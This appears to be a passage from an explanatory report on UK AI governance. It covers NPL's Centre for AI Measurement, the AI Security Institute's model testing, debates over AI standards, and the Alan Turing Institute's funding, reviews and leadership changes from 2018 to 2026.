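In September 2026 the Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on which testing problems it should tackle first, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) held the centre's official launch on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes work on defining what a test measures, stating how uncertain the result is, and making results repeatable and comparable.

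The speakers' biographies suggest where the expertise has gone. Stacie Hoffmann, who heads the centre, used to oversee the Hub for DSIT. Ana Alania, who manages NPL's AI programme, came from the Turing's public policy programme.

The Turing still does research on assurance. Christopher Burr, who was on the launch programme, leads its work on trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure and is testing the approach in air traffic control. He also founded a free software platform for building assurance cases. An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, such as that it will warn controllers in time, with the argument and evidence for it. Unlike a management certificate, it covers a particular system, and a critic can challenge any step of the argument.

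### What the AI Security Institute does differently

In the 2023 white paper, ministers thought it "premature" to regulate large language models specifically. By November that year, they had set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to examine the most advanced models directly. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* calls it the first government-backed organisation of its kind.

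The AI Security Institute tests particular models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The Hub could help someone find a standard for testing AI, and the Turing could advise an official on how to run a project, but neither had the job of testing models or a standing arrangement with the leading companies to examine unreleased ones. The institute also does more of its work through software than through documents. Several other countries' safety institutes use its free testing framework, Inspect.

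The institute's access to models depends on companies' goodwill, because no law obliges them to provide it. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Standards are less exposed to that kind of pressure because anyone can use them once they are published, but they cannot help people find faults in a model they are not allowed to test.

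The work of the institute and NPL is now beginning to overlap. The UK government coordinates an international network of AI safety institutes, which has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Can standards keep pace with frontier models?

Sceptics can point to ISO/IEC 42001, which experts were already drafting in September 2021 but which appeared more than two years later, after the release of ChatGPT. If the drafters had set detailed tests for the language models of 2021, those tests would have been out of date by publication. Assurers face the same difficulty. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* lists the pace of change in AI among the main challenges that DSIT heard about from the industry and others. In Canada, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report* (2024)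 found uncertainty about whether the coming AI standards would be ready to support certification.

Defenders of standards can use the same example. ISO/IEC 42001 did not go out of date when chatbots arrived, because a duty to assess risks and put someone in charge of them applies to any model. The government also argued in the white paper that standards can make regulation more flexible.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of standard. A management standard lasts because it contains little about any particular model. A standard that specified how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon would be far more informative, but it might need rewriting every few months, and committees that work by consensus are badly suited to that. They could do better with standards that fall between the two, covering how to describe a test, report its uncertainty and let someone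 else repeat it, because these can stay the same while the tests change. NPL is working in this area.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another route, in which Inspect becomes the industry's standard tool. Inspect is software, so programmers can update it in days. The drawback is that one government institute would decide how everyone tested AI, rather than a committee open to many countries and interests. They also want the institute to help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, with UKAS certifying the firms that meet them. This would bring together frontier testing and everyday assurance, which ministers had kept apart in 2021. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. They argue that no other public body is better placed, but NPL already has a contract until March 2030 to do part of the same work.

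## The Turing as national research hub, under Adrian Smith and after

The largest job ministers gave the Turing in 2021 was to link the country's regional AI research groups, as the hub of UKRI's planned National AI Research and Innovation Programme. For example, if a manufacturer in Leeds wanted to predict when its machines would fail, someone at the Turing might have known that the best team to help was in Belfast, and where that team could get enough computing power.

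Besides coordination, the UK government wanted the programme to produce new AI technologies, back high-risk ideas, train and keep researchers, and help businesses and public services adopt AI. Its ambitions included "leading the world in the development of frontier AI", though ministers did not assign that goal to the Turing.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) gave the Turing extra money in 2021/22 to prepare for a role that UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22* describes as "at the centre of a potential UKRI National AI Programme". The word "potential" suggests that funders had not settled the programme when they started paying the Turing to prepare.

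### Where UKRI's money went

UKRI funded much of what ministers had promised, but it mostly chose organisations other than the Turing to lead the work. In June 2023 it put £31 million into research on responsible AI at the University of Southampton (UK Government, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*). That autumn, UKRI (2023) announced £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI. EPSRC also spent £80 million on nine research hubs across the country (Erlangen AI Hub, *EPSRC AI hubs*). These three investments total £228 million, more than twice what the government later gave the Turing for five years.

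The Turing had been more prominent before ministers called it the hub. In December 2018, UKRI announced £48 million for two large programmes that the Turing helped to lead (University of Southampton, *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research*, 2018). One applied AI to science, industry and government. In the other, researchers worked with the British Library to study the human effects of the industrial revolution.

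The grants alone don't show whether the Turing coordinated the national programme, because an organisation can coordinate research without holding the money. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the report of a panel that assessed the institute during 2023, provides better evidence. The panel found no agreed account of how the Turing related to other bodies, including Responsible AI UK, the consortium led from Southampton. Some academics worried that the Turing was competing with them for grants. The panel asked EPSRC to agree with the institute on when it could enter UKRI's funding competitions, which would probably have been settled already if the Turing had been coordinating the national programme.

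The panel also heard several different ideas of what a "national institute" was. In March 2024, two and a half years after the strategy, EPSRC was still asking the Turing to "build consensus" on what the term meant. According to UKRI, EPSRC's executive chair, Charlotte Deane, is responsible for the UKRI AI Programme. UKRI has since announced two new AI research labs, with up to £60 million between them, and expects them to work "alongside" the Turing.

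The Turing did bring people together on a smaller scale. Companies and foreign partners told the panel that it was a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. But the panel pointed out that introducing a company to researchers who already work with the Turing is different from helping any suitable university form its own partnership. There is good evidence that the Turing made introductions and ran joint projects, but little that it coordinated the national programme.

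### The Turing AI Fellowships

The institute had a smaller part in the Turing AI Fellowships than the name may suggest. It delivered the first round in 2019, according to the UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. In November 2020, UKRI announced a group of "Acceleration" fellowships for researchers with high potential, and the scheme later added fellowships for researchers already among the best in the world.

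The fellowships and the institute share Turing's name, which has confused people. UKAuthority's *UKRI announces investment in AI research ecosystem* placed two of the 2023 fellowships "at the Alan Turing Institute". UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* lists the same £8 million as paying for two "Turing AI World Leading Researcher Fellowships", where "Turing" is part of the award's name and doesn't indicate where the holder works.

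In autumn 2026, UKRI (2026) announced funding for 20 more fellows. The University of Oxford's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026) reports that two are Oxford academics. The awards show that UKRI is still investing in AI researchers, as ministers had promised, but they aren't evidence of how well the institute is doing.

### Adrian Smith and the limits of his job

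Sir Adrian Smith was the Turing's director and chief executive from 2018 to 2023. He is a statistician who helped make Bayesian methods practical. A Bayesian starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence arrives, but the calculations for complicated problems were usually too hard to do exactly. In 1990 Smith and Alan Gelfand showed how statisticians could get good approximate answers by having a computer draw many random samples. Smith was also president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, from 2020 to 2025, so he led both organisations for nearly three years.

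Smith ran the institute day to day, and his staff produced its new strategy and took on the AI Standards Hub. But the agreement that set up the Turing limited his freedom by involving the trustees in operational decisions and giving every board member a veto. A single trustee could, for example, have stopped him from opening a programme to universities outside the partnership. The founding universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) had a strong position on the board, although by 2023 they no longer paid towards the institute's core costs.

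EPSRC was also a member of the joint venture, and it controlled the core grant of about £15 million a year, which paid for rent, managers, lawyers, computers and some research. In the couple of years before the review, EPSRC had awarded the grant one year at a time. The panel thought this had been "detrimental", because the Turing could not start a long programme without risking that the money would run out. Smith could ask for a longer settlement and seek money from companies and other departments, but he could not decide how UKRI spent its AI budget.

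Smith gave his clearest public account of the Turing's purpose in June 2023, when he was defending the institute. In Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, he said its role was to apply data science and AI to "key national and global challenges" and to bring together experts from across the country. He thought the government needed "a trusted adviser" on AI and that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to be one. He also wanted ministers to invest significantly in AI research.

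The evidence that the Turing could be that adviser was mixed. Some departments trusted it, and the 2023 panel praised its ethics guidance, but other officials said it could not always work as fast as they needed. The panel partly agreed with Smith about funding, concluding that the Turing would need a clearer mandate and much more money to advise government on a large scale.

### What the 2023 review found

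Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Its members read the institute's documents and interviewed its staff, partners and critics, while auditors from UKRI separately examined its governance and its use of grants. The review was reasonably thorough but not completely detached. EPSRC commissioned it while holding a seat on the Turing's board, and two of the six outside members came from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, a partner of the Turing.

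The panel thought much of the research was excellent. One example was IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice up to six months ahead and needs about 2,000 times less computing than older methods. Another was Project Bluebird, in which the Turing worked with the air traffic control company NATS on AI that could manage a section of airspace.

The panel mainly doubted whether the Turing was doing things that universities could not do themselves. This is central to value for money, because if EPSRC pays the Turing for a good study that a team in Manchester would have done anyway, the country gains a study but little from having a national institute. The panel found that some projects passed this test and others did not.

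The financial evidence was worse, and the panel struggled to work out how the institute had used its core grant. UKRI's auditors found that staff did not complete timesheets consistently, so the Turing could not show that the hours it charged to some projects matched the hours worked. The auditors gave it only "limited assurance" on its use of grants. They did not report that anyone had misused money, and a separate audit of governance gave a better rating of "moderate".

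The panel still recommended five more years of funding, at no less than £15 million a year. It set four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a financial plan. By March 2024 the Turing had rewritten its constitution, according to its new chief executive, Jean Innes.

### The criticism over large language models

Many critics thought the Turing had missed the most important development in its field, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They wanted the government to wind it down and build a national laboratory called Sentinel. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes Martin Goodson, then of the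 Royal Statistical Society, who called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

The Turing cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to build a rival to ChatGPT. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to train and develop (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That was several times the Turing's yearly core grant. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a budget of about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI researchers. British universities had fallen behind too. According to Times Higher Education, DeepMind produced the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020.

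The Turing's failure to foresee the rise of language models is harder to excuse, because foreseeing it needed only a few well-informed people and a willingness to change plans. The Tony Blair Institute complained that even the latest strategies from the Turing, Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of language models. The Turing's strategy, Turing 2.0, came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. EPSRC's summary lists three goals, ten principles and three "grand challenges", and language models do not appear among them.

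Smith called the criticism "ill-informed" and said the Blair institute had not consulted widely. He pointed to the Turing's partnerships with industry and the public sector, which was a fair defence of its applied work but did not show that it had kept up with the leading AI companies.

The institute responded to large language models once they became famous. In February 2023 it held a symposium on them for about 350 people, and BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023) praised the institute's "very proactive role". In September the Alan Turing Institute (2023) sent its researchers' views to a House of Lords inquiry. Innes told the same inquiry that the models had been "current in the research community for some time". She was right, which makes their absence from the institute's strategy more puzzling.

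At that hearing she sat beside Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers had already turned to the Taskforce, rather than the Turing, for work on the most advanced models.

Some critics also blamed the Turing's interest in ethics. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) described the institute as getting lost in "highly politicized ethics debates". That is rather unfair as a description of the guidance for public servants, because ministers had specifically asked for it.

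### From three grand challenges to defence

Turing 2.0 was an attempt to do fewer things. Its grand challenges were health, the environment, and defence and national security, so the move towards defence began while Smith was still in charge. The 2023 panel liked the narrower focus but could not tell which existing projects would stop.

In March 2024 the chancellor gave the Turing £100 million over five years to pursue all three challenges. That averaged £20 million a year, a third more than the minimum the panel had recommended. UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, said in its announcement, *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*, that the Turing had "helped to cement the UK's position as a leader" in AI.

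Despite having more money, the Turing began a redundancy consultation in October 2024 that affected about 140 of its 440 staff, though not all of them necessarily lost their jobs. In December, 93 employees wrote to the board to say they had no confidence in the leadership. They complained about the institute's direction, poor decisions and a lack of accountability. If the workforce was still about 440, roughly one employee in five signed.

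The Alan Turing Institute (2025) defended the cuts in its annual report. Managers had reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. They said the "crucial lesson" of the first ten years was that the institute "must focus". In saying this, they also admitted that critics had been partly right about value for money, since the Turing had spread its staff across far more projects than it now thought worthwhile.

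In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Turing to demand a bigger change. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025) quotes him as saying that defence and national security "should form a core" of its activities. Kyle also wanted new leadership. The Turing is an independent charity, so he could not dismiss its chief executive himself, but he warned that the government might review its long-term funding in 2026.

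In August 2025, staff took their concerns about governance and culture to the Charity Commission. The commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed the case in March 2026 without opening a statutory inquiry. Innes had announced in September 2025 that she would leave, and Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, later became interim chief executive.

Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* in October that the institute's new programme still covered health and the environment as well as defence. Its next appointment pointed more clearly towards security. In February 2026 the Turing chose George Williamson as chief executive, to start in May. He was running His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for national security. The chair, Doug Gurr, left in April to lead the competition regulator.

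### The two verdicts of 2026

On 2 April 2026 UKRI published an independent panel's findings on the Turing's focus, performance and contribution as a national institute. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), was harsher than the findings, because the panel had not judged the research itself to be poor.

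The panel wanted the Turing to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also recommended clearer priorities and governance, outside scientific advice, a stronger voice for partners and other stakeholders, and an agreed way to measure value for money. UKRI said it would help Williamson produce a plan by September, which would then be independently assessed.

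A single mission built around defence is hard to reconcile with the role ministers described in 2021, because a hub for all of British AI research would have to serve researchers in medicine, farming or pure mathematics as well as security. UKRI did not say it was abandoning the earlier idea, but it is unreasonable to expect the Turing to do both jobs well on its current budget.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". UKRI had also called its spring exercise a midterm review, so it is unclear whether the November findings came from that exercise or from the assessment of the new plan. The verdicts are compatible either way, since an institute can be improving without yet giving satisfactory value, and Williamson had been due to start only six months earlier.

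### Which problems began under Smith

The trustees' vetoes predated Smith's appointment and lasted throughout his term. He could not have removed them without the founders' agreement, and he could not make EPSRC fund the Turing for more than a year at a time. He had more control over the number of projects and the quality of the timesheets, so it is fairer to hold him partly responsible for those.

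The redundancies and the staff revolt came under Innes. Some cuts were probably unavoidable, because the 2023 panel had told the institute to list the activities it would discontinue, but the staff's complaints about managers' behaviour date from her tenure. Senior leadership lacked diversity under both Smith and Innes. The panel noted this in 2023, and in March 2024, after the Turing gave four senior posts to men, about 180 staff signed a letter of concern.

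The Turing seems to have lost its outside scientific advice later. In 2023 the panel interviewed Tom Rodden as a member of the institute's Science and Innovation Advisory Group, but in 2026 the reviewers spoke of "reinstating" external advice, which implies that the institute had let it lapse.

Ministers added to the difficulty by changing what they wanted from the Turing. In 2021 they wanted a hub for the whole country. In March 2024 they funded five years of work on health, the environment and defence. In July 2025, after a change of government, Kyle told the Turing to put defence at its core.
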